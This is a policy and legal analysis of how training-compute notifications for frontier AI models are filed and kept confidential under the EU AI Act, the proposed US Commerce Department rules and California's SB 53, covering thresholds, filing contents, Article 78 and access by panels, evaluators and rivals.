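# Confidentiality of frontier AI training notifications in the EU, the United States and California

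## What training notifications are and why their secrecy is disputed

A training notification is a developer's report to a government that it is training, plans to train or has trained an artificial intelligence model above a set size. Of the three jurisdictions in this report, only the European Union has a duty of this kind in force, under its AI Act. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting scheme in 2024 that never became a final rule. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 requires reports on incidents and risks but no notice of training.

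A filing may contain only a few facts, but people want them for different purposes. A regulator can use them to decide which models need scrutiny. A rival company can use them to guess when a competitor will launch, and a foreign intelligence service can use them to decide where to look. A citizen might want to know what the regulator knew. The dispute over secrecy is about which of these people and organizations the law should allow to see the filing.

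### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust these numbers to improve its outputs, repeating the process an enormous number of times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

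Total FLOP is different from hardware speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The AI Act sets a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on total FLOP, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that total in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed. The US proposal and SB 53 both set the threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations.

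A threshold based on training compute can be applied before a model's capabilities are known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that capabilities are hard to regulate directly because people often discover them only after training, or even after release. A company about to spend millions of dollars on a run has good reason to estimate the number of operations beforehand, and Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or its data. Cost also rises with compute. They put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range does not affect most small firms and universities.

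Compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler say that compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts capability, which in turn predicts risk, but each step is imperfect. They would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. *Beyond Training* (2026) also cautions that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes for longer each time someone uses it.

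The rules for counting training computation also differ. The AI Act's recitals include the computation spent on synthetic data and on fine-tuning (further training of a model after the main run). The US proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning, but Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. An outsider should be careful about comparing figures without knowing how each was counted.

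### Where the three regimes stand

In the EU, the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold condition or the provider learns that it will. This duty is in force. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has had powers to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

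The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was responsible for the US scheme. It surveyed developers in January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024), but it never finalised the rule. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a federal approach that still relied largely on voluntary safeguards in November 2026, with bills to impose mandatory requirements pending in Congress.

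California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of certain risk assessments. A compute threshold determines which developers the law covers, but they do not have to give notice when they cross it. New York will come slightly closer to a register of training runs in January 2027, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a portal where companies register themselves rather than their training runs.

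### What a filing can reveal

Even a minimal notification reveals that a model exists or soon will, a fact the developer may not have announced. An EU notification also includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*. It can come before training is complete because, according to Commission guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a large run needs computing resources set aside in advance, so the provider can foresee crossing the compute threshold.

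The US proposal would have required much more information. Developers would have told BIS about runs planned for the next six months, then answered questions about who owns and holds the model's weights, how the company protects them against theft, and what its red-teaming (a structured search for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities) found. The executive order behind the proposal also called for the location and total computing power of large clusters of networked machines. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive".

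Some of these facts reveal more when combined. Total compute is roughly the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs, so anyone who has two of these quantities can estimate the third. A cluster at the proposal's reporting threshold, 10^20 operations per second, would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because no cluster sustains that speed. A rival who knew the cluster and the starting date could make a fair guess at when such a run would end.

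Removing the company's name from a notification may not do much to hide its identity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. With so few companies, the size and month of a run could be enough to identify the developer.

### The case for secrecy

Lawyers use two main labels for commercial information that a company wants to protect. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method easily meets this definition, but the date of a training run is a less clear case because it may lose its value to rivals once the model launches. Confidential business information is a looser category that covers commercial facts a company treats as private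 and whose release could harm it, whether or not they qualify as trade secrets. The terms of a contract for computing power might be an example.

It matters who has to label information as confidential. BIS told companies commenting on its 2024 proposal to mark each confidential page, cite a specific legal authority for the claim and supply a public version. But it deemed all answers to its industry surveys business confidential from the start, so nobody has to separate facts that are harmless to disclose from those that are harmful.

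The developer's best argument for secrecy is that if the government publishes a compulsory filing, competitors get for free information that the developer paid to produce. Some of those competitors may be abroad and have no duty to file anything in return. Secrecy may also improve the filings, because a company that expects its answers to become public has a reason to answer narrowly, especially about which safety tests went badly. This is a guess about how companies would behave, though a reasonable one.

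The state's main concern is theft. Model weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them gets the result of the whole training run. A document that gives the location of the hardware, its protections and the dangerous abilities that testers found would help a foreign intelligence service plan to steal the model. BIS wanted its data partly to judge whether safeguards against theft and misuse by foreign adversaries were adequate, and releasing the details would have worked against that purpose.

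This argument is very strong for security measures and some test results. It is weaker for the fact that a model exists, and weaker still once the model is on sale.

### The case for publication

The public bears some of the risk from these models but, without publication, cannot tell whether the regulator received a filing or acted on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public disclosure is much more likely to produce accountability, because journalists, civil society and academic researchers can then act on it alongside governments. The report concedes that transparency can conflict with other values, including security and trade secrets, and that transparency alone does not repair harm. But it argues that companies could still disclose more than they do now without sacrificing those values.

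The dispute over secrecy also concerns accuracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing compute rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use. Publication is a poor substitute for verification because it does not correct false figures. However, it gives employees, cloud providers and rivals a chance to notice that a run is missing from the list, which they cannot do if the list is secret.

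Researchers would gain evidence for policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait, and presents disclosure by companies as a way to ease it. Other states have a different interest, since a government that holds back its own developers would like some assurance that its neighbours are not secretly racing ahead.

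The arguments for secrecy and for openness conflict mainly over the existence, size and timing of models that nobody outside the company has yet seen. Few advocates of openness need the floor plan of a data centre, and a developer loses little when an official list names a model that anyone can already buy. Delaying disclosure would resolve some of the conflict, but not for people who want to object before training is finished.

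### Bans, exemptions and four audiences

Suppose a developer tells an agency it has begun a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and a journalist asks for a copy of the notice. Under a disclosure ban, the agency must refuse, even if its officials think releasing the notice would be useful. Under a disclosure exemption, the agency may refuse, because public records law does not compel release, but it may also publish the notice unless another rule, such as one protecting trade secrets, forbids it.

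The three regimes treat confidentiality differently. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute under which BIS collected its information, prohibits publishing or disclosing that information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the confidential risk assessments from the California Public Records Act, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Article 52 of the AI Act instead requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

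A training notification has four potential audiences: the agency that receives it, other domestic authorities, foreign governments, and the public. A rule that bars public disclosure may still leave the others plenty of access. BIS, for instance, surveys industry at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department and NASA, so the findings also go to other parts of government. A state could likewise share a filing with an ally under an agreement while withholding it from its own press. But a state cannot publish a filing without also disclosing it to every foreign government, and no agency can reverse that disclosure.

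Officials can also disclose only part of the information. The AI Office sent its first formal questions about model safety in August 2026. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, but according to Mondaq, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

### The international question

States have not agreed to limit large training runs and register those they allow, so it is unclear how much of such a register they would publish. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties would not trust each other. They accept that the political will is lacking for now. The EU, however, has renewed its push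 for a global pact on AI, according to a November 2026 *Financial Times* report relayed by Uuk.

The answer depends partly on where the agreement sets its compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify such thresholds. All four would ban training above a ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also set a lower threshold, above which a run would need a licence or monitoring, at 10^22 FLOP in one proposal and 10^25 in the other two. A register would presumably list the runs between the two thresholds.

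At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000 in hardware time. A register with that threshold could include many university groups and small firms, so states could publish totals without exposing any one of them. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the register would list a few wealthy developers, and an informed reader could often identify one from a single entry. The EU's current filings and those BIS proposed to collect are much closer to this second kind, so how they are treated is the nearest available evidence of what states would be willing to publish.

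## When a developer must notify the European Commission, and of what

The EU's notification duty comes from two articles of the AI Act. Article 51 determines which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, and Article 52 sets out what the provider must then do. A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

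Both articles are short, and most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that reads the Act differently should expect to defend its reading.

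### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to assess before a model is trained, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and providers must notify the European Commission of models above that threshold. The Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models below the threshold unless it has designated them as posing systemic risk.

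A company can also have to notify the European Commission because it modified someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It must then send its own notification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large now but expects more in future.

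### When the two weeks begin

The two weeks are a maximum, since Article 52 also requires the provider to notify "without delay". For a large run, the period normally starts when the provider learns that the model will cross the threshold, long before the 10^25th operation. Providers plan these runs in advance, so Recital 112, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, assumes they will know before the model reaches the threshold.

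Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate all the compute the model will use before starting the large pre-training run (the main run, which builds the model's general capabilities). If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from making it to notify the Commission. A provider that makes its estimate a month before the run would therefore notify the Commission before training begins, while one that makes it the day before could notify almost two weeks into the run. In either case, the Commission would probably learn of the model well before the public does.

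If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. It cannot avoid the duty to notify by not monitoring, because the European Commission considers it enough that the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold.

The monitoring continues after release. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so further training can push a model over the threshold when it is already on sale. A company can also release a product under a new name without having a new model to notify. The Commission acknowledges that distinguishing a new model from an existing one under a new name may require technical details that are not public. Counting product launches would therefore give outsiders a poor estimate of how many notifications the AI Office should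 have received.

### Estimating a run that has not happened yet

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average fraction of that speed they achieve. The other starts from the model's design. For many large language models a good approximation is:

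C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The factor of 6 is roughly the number of operations that each parameter requires for each token.

As a general rule, the developer should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer has an existing model write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10. If those examples are not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

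It can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. A distilled model can therefore benefit from a very large training run that is not counted in its own total.

The European Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up using 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so it must keep counting even after a low estimate.

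### What the notification contains

Article 52 requires the provider to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. To do so, the provider should give its compute estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and explain any approximations in its method. The guidelines do not list the test results and security measures that BIS wanted from American developers.

The description of the method may be more sensitive than the total training compute. A provider can hardly explain a hardware-based estimate without mentioning its chips and how long they will run. An estimate based on the model's design depends on the number of parameters and training tokens, and anyone who knew the total compute and the number of parameters could work out the number of tokens by dividing. The provider may choose its method, so it has some control over which of these facts it shares.

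Providers must send notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An earlier version of that page, copied in Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, instead gave an e-mail address for the AI Office and offered practical guidance on notifying.

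Companies also use EU SEND to submit other documents that are easy to confuse with the notification. These include serious incident reports, as well as the safety frameworks and model reports submitted under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act. Companies that have not signed the code use EU SEND to explain how they intend to comply with the Act.

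Separately, every provider of a model with systemic risk must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and update it for as long as the model exists. The European Commission receives this documentation only if the AI Office requests it, either for itself or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office may therefore hold a notification for a model and know very little about how the model works. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to both documents, but the notification would reveal much less to anyone who obtained it.

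### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can submit arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The most promising argument is usually that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. Each year, a provider will find it easier to obtain this exception for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

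Safety measures are not a good argument that a model poses no risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon but its developer has trained it to refuse, the European Commission would say that the model still poses the risk and that the developer is managing it. The developer can use the same measures to meet its other duties under the Act.

A provider that challenges its model's classification has the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises it to include anything else relevant to the model's capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, how the provider selected and processed the data, its training techniques and the tools it expects the model to use. A notification without a challenge contains little of this. A developer that wants to avoid regulation therefore has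 to give the Commission the kind of information it would most want to keep from rivals, and some may prefer to accept the classification.

While the Commission considers the arguments, the provider must still comply with the rules for models with systemic risk. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision, so that the provider can see the file and respond. Rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but only for as long as the facts hold. The provider must notify again if those facts change substantially or if the information behind the decision turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

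### Designation by the Commission

If the Commission becomes aware of a model that a provider should have notified it about, it can designate the model even without a notification. The provider's duties still date from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the designation. The provider can ask for reassessment after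 six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

Designation therefore covers some cases that a compute threshold misses. But the Commission or the panel must first know about the model, which is much easier when the model is on sale than when its developer uses it only in-house.

### Models kept for internal use

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and never releases it, but its researchers use the model to write code and design experiments. Does the developer have to notify the Commission?

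The text of the AI Act supports a good case that a developer need not notify the Commission of a model it keeps to itself. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which contains several other provisions that support this reading. Article 2(8) puts research, testing and development outside the Act until the model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 52 imposes the duty to notify only on providers. A provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not obviously supplied it to anyone.

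The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines, treating a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In a later FAQ, the Commission says that internal use counts "at least" in these cases, so other internal uses may also count.

On this view, a developer would have to notify the Commission of a large unreleased model that checks every transaction for its European customers, or one that ranks job applicants in Europe. It would probably not have to notify the Commission of a model that only tests ideas for new training methods. It is less clear whether an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products is essential to those products, or merely a faster way to do what the staff could do themselves. The same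 question arises when a company distills a large model into a smaller one and sells only the smaller one, whose own training compute could be below the threshold.

The first reading is also hard to reconcile with recital 112, which clearly envisages notification before training is complete. Every model is in development at that point, so the exclusion for development would seem to cover all of them. The most likely answer is that the provider's intention matters. The guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. On that basis, a developer must notify early if it plans a European release, but not if it plans only internal research. If a developer doing internal research later decided on a European release, the two weeks would presumably begin then.

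The Commission's reading seems preferable where a hidden model serves customers, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by putting a thin product in front of the model. It is less convincing for a model used only for research, where the text of the Act weighs most strongly against it. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, developers could lawfully withhold notification of some of the largest models, and neither the AI Office nor the public can easily check what a developer says it intends to do with them.

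### Dates, fines and the threshold

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the guidelines, companies that were already training a model with systemic risk for the EU market, or planning to, had two weeks from that date to notify. In the first year, the AI Office focused on helping companies comply with the more complicated rules, but the European Commission described notification as straightforward and expected it without further delay.

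Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, which include most of those that can afford these training runs.

Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts every version from the same pre-training run as one model, so a version released in late 2026 could also have until the 2027 deadline if the original model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

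The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left these arrangements largely unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 52. The Omnibus mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that it expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also gives the Commission new powers to amend technical parts of the legislation, but none of the powers listed in its recitals concerns training compute.

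Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, which it can adopt without the full legislative procedure. The Commission's FAQ still gave the threshold as 10^25 in April 2026.

There are reasonable arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^25 FLOP with models that are far from the most advanced, and the AI Office will spend time on filings from which it learns little. This favours a higher figure, perhaps the 10^26 that California uses. But better algorithms allow developers to get the same capability from less training compute, and models that compute for longer when in use may need even less. This suggests that a higher threshold would miss some dangerous models, and that even the present one might.

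Instead of raising the threshold, the Commission could exempt weaker models through the exception in Article 52(2). To qualify, developers would have to disclose a good deal about how they built their models. A higher threshold would avoid these disclosures, but the AI Office would then have fewer companies in its files, and each would be easier to identify from any figures the Commission published.

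## How the Commission must protect a notification

Two provisions limit what EU officials may do with a notification. Article 78 of the AI Act protects information that authorities obtain while applying the Act. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds people who work for EU institutions to professional secrecy. The EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended much of the Act but did not change Article 78.

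Both rules protect interests rather than whole documents. The Commission therefore has to judge each fact in a notification separately, and its conclusion can change over time.

### Whether Article 78 applies to a notification

The text leaves some doubt about whether Article 78's confidentiality rules cover notifications. Article 53(7) applies those rules to the technical documentation and other material that providers of general-purpose models supply. Article 55(3) does the same for information from providers of models with systemic risk, such as reports of serious incidents. But each clause covers only information obtained "pursuant to this Article", and developers send notifications under Article 52, which has no such clause. A lawyer could argue that the legislature left notifications out on purpose.

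This argument is weak because Article 78(1) covers whatever the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks under the Act, which include receiving notifications. The Act also repeats the rule where it would already apply. For example, Article 78(1) names national market surveillance authorities, yet Articles 70(5) and 74(14), in the adopted text from the Council of the EU, again require them to follow it. The European Commission's *Recital 167* likewise calls for confidentiality from all parties involved in applying the Act. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) are therefore better read as reminders, and Article 78 as covering a notification directly.

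### What Article 78 requires

Paragraph 1 requires confidentiality from the Commission, the market surveillance authorities that check AI products in each country, the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. The last group is broad enough to include an outside expert or a contractor who maintains the AI Office's computers.

The Commission must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and other intellectual property, as well as public and national security, investigations, legal proceedings and classified information. For a notification, business secrets and security matter most. Even if a developer agrees to the publication of a description of its hardware, the Commission might still have to withhold it if the details would help someone steal the model, because the developer cannot waive the public's interest in security.

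Paragraph 1 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. That article protects people who reveal a trade secret while exercising freedom of expression, or who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. It mainly helps journalists and whistleblowers. Verdict reported in August 2026 that the EU had introduced a whistleblower tool with confidentiality measures for submissions, so an employee who suspects that a company has failed to notify a model can also report it without going public.

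Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. This limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose, so Oxford Law Blogs (2025) misreads the phrase when it criticises the article for permitting disclosure only where "strictly necessary". Its broader complaint that the article favours secrecy is better founded, since Article 78 contains no general exception for disclosure in the public interest.

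The limit on requests does little to shorten the notification itself, because the developer sends it under Article 52 without being asked. It matters more for follow-up questions. The AI Office could ask which data centre would host a run only if it needed the answer for its work. The limit probably does not apply to the details about architecture and data that the Commission advises developers to include when they challenge a classification, because the Commission does not require them.

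Paragraph 2 also requires authorities to put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. It sets no technical standard for security and no deadline for deletion. While a model is on the market, the AI Office can reasonably say that it needs the notification to supervise the provider.

The Commission may also need the notification for years afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations of models and proceedings to fine their providers. It gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if the conduct is continuous. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court extends it further. A notification is evidence of when the provider told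 the Commission about a model and what the provider claimed, so the Commission could justify keeping the notification long after the model is obsolete.

Article 78(3) mainly concerns AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. Before disclosing certain sensitive information about these systems, an authority must consult the national authority that supplied it and the body using the system. Article 78 gives a model's developer no comparable right to be consulted.

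Under paragraph 4 of Article 78, authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still supply information when national criminal law requires it. If a notification revealed an urgent danger, the Commission could therefore warn national authorities without breaching the article. Paragraph 5 allows some sharing with regulators outside the EU.

None of these paragraphs clearly prevents the Commission from using a notification for a different purpose, such as a competition inquiry. The Omnibus added an explicit rule against such reuse, but only for information that the AI Office collects under its new powers to supervise AI systems. For models, a developer would have to rely on general principles of EU law and on the deletion rule, which at least implies that the authority obtained the data for a particular purpose.

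### Professional secrecy

Article 339 forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after they leave, so a former AI Office employee who joins an AI company may not tell the new employer what a rival's notification contained.

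The Treaty does not define professional secrecy, but in its 2006 judgment in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt*, the court now known as the General Court set three conditions for information to be covered. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm to the person who supplied it or to someone else, and the interest in keeping it secret must objectively deserve protection.

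An unannounced plan to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP easily meets all three conditions. Few people know about it, rivals could use it to time their own launches, and a company has a legitimate interest in choosing when to announce its products. Once the model is on sale, its existence no longer meets the first condition, although details of the hardware may still meet it. A developer that only wanted to hide a late notification to the Commission would struggle to meet the third condition, because the court held in the same case that a company's interest in concealing the details of an infringement deserves no particular protection.

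### Officials in the AI Office and elsewhere in the Commission

Article 3(47) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission as a whole. In law, a developer that notifies the AI Office therefore notifies the whole Commission, which has many departments.

Article 78 does not prevent people outside the AI Office from reading a notification, but the Commission's 2015 security rules treat information covered by professional secrecy as sensitive and allow access only to people who need it for their work. This should keep a notification away from most Commission staff. However, the Commission decides who needs it, and the developer has no right to a list of those who have read it.

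### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names the panel's 60 members, most of whom work in academia, and reports that each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Members serve renewable two-year terms. In October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, so the panel already deals with sensitive subjects.

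*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* extends Article 339 and the Commission's security rules to these experts. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. If an expert breaks the confidentiality rules, the Commission may take appropriate measures, including dismissal from the panel. Losing a panel seat is a milder penalty for a professor with a permanent post elsewhere than losing a career is for an official, though a court might also hold the expert liable.

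Panel membership does not by itself entitle anyone to read company documents. The expert leading a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider if at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) approves. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the complete request, and the Commission issues any resulting demand to the provider.

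If the provider supplies the information, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see it, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it solely for the stated purpose and explain how the experts will keep it safe. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

These conditions are fairly strict, but they apply to information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. The regulation has no procedure for showing experts a notification already in the AI Office's files. The Commission could presumably give one to an expert it had asked to advise on a model's classification. The expert would have the same duty of secrecy, but neither the panel's vote nor the time limit would clearly apply.

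A formal alert could also spread information more widely within the panel. At least a simple majority of members must vote for it, and members need to know something about the model to vote sensibly. The AI Office must also inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before taking measures in response. The regulation provides a secure interface for sending alerts but does not specify how much of the evidence each voting member should see.

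### Outside evaluators

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It can choose them from the scientific panel, through an open call or through public procurement, so some may be contractors. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert has, or has access to, adequate procedures for protecting information.

Evaluators must follow Article 339 and the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The July 2026 regulation also applies Article 78(2) to them, with any necessary adjustments, so they too must request only the information they need, protect it and delete it afterwards. The Commission can end an evaluator's appointment if the evaluator fails to protect information adequately. When assessing an evaluator's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI providers over at least the previous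 12 months.

A provider can object to an evaluator who lacks independence or expertise. The regulation does not explicitly allow objections about the security of the evaluator's computers, though a careful provider would probably raise one anyway.

Evaluators may never need to see a notification, because their job is to test the model. But the Commission can require the provider to give them access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, which are much more valuable than a notification. This can include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

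### National authorities

Developers send their notifications to the Commission, not to national authorities, and the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority may still need information about a model, for instance when investigating a recruitment tool built on it. If it cannot complete the investigation without that information, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant and do so within 30 days.

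The authority must then protect the information under Article 78. However, under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work from market surveillance authorities. A notification could therefore pass from the AI Office to a national regulator and then to an equality body. This is unlikely to be common, because an equality body investigating a recruitment tool, for example, would learn little about whether it discriminates from the amount of compute used in training.

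### Submitting documents and marking secrets

EU SEND, the platform for notifications, is only part of the Commission's system for receiving confidential material. Evaluations and fine proceedings have their own submission rules, which do not apply to ordinary notifications. For both, companies must submit documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, a certified signature that verifies who signed. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. It accepts registered post only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, and hand delivery only if registered post is also impossible or exceedingly difficult.

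Neither Article 52 nor Article 78 requires a developer to mark the confidential passages in its notification or to provide a public version. The developer does not lose protection by leaving passages unmarked, but marking them is sensible because an official may not know which facts rivals have already worked out.

Marking confidential information becomes more important if the Commission opens proceedings to fine a company. The Commission can then require anyone whose documents are in the file to identify the confidential parts, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what they removed. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.

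The Commission can also reject a claim, either because the information is not confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It must tell the company first and allow a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission can order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week after notifying the company before disclosing the information. That gives the company just enough time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision.

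### When a rival is under investigation

Suppose the Commission wants to fine developer A for failing to notify it of a model, and cites developer B's notification to show that a similar company filed on time. Developer A has a right to defend itself, which may include seeing some of the evidence from B.

Developer A can ask for access to the file once it has received the Commission's preliminary findings. It then receives every document cited in those findings, with business secrets redacted. A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the documents without redactions if A has given the Commission their names. They may not show the confidential parts to A or use them outside these and related proceedings. The Commission can also require them to read the documents on its premises.

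The Commission must inform developer B that others may gain access, but B cannot veto that access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from A's outside advisers if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance to A's defence. A also cannot see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with other authorities, unless the Commission needs to use the information to prove an infringement.

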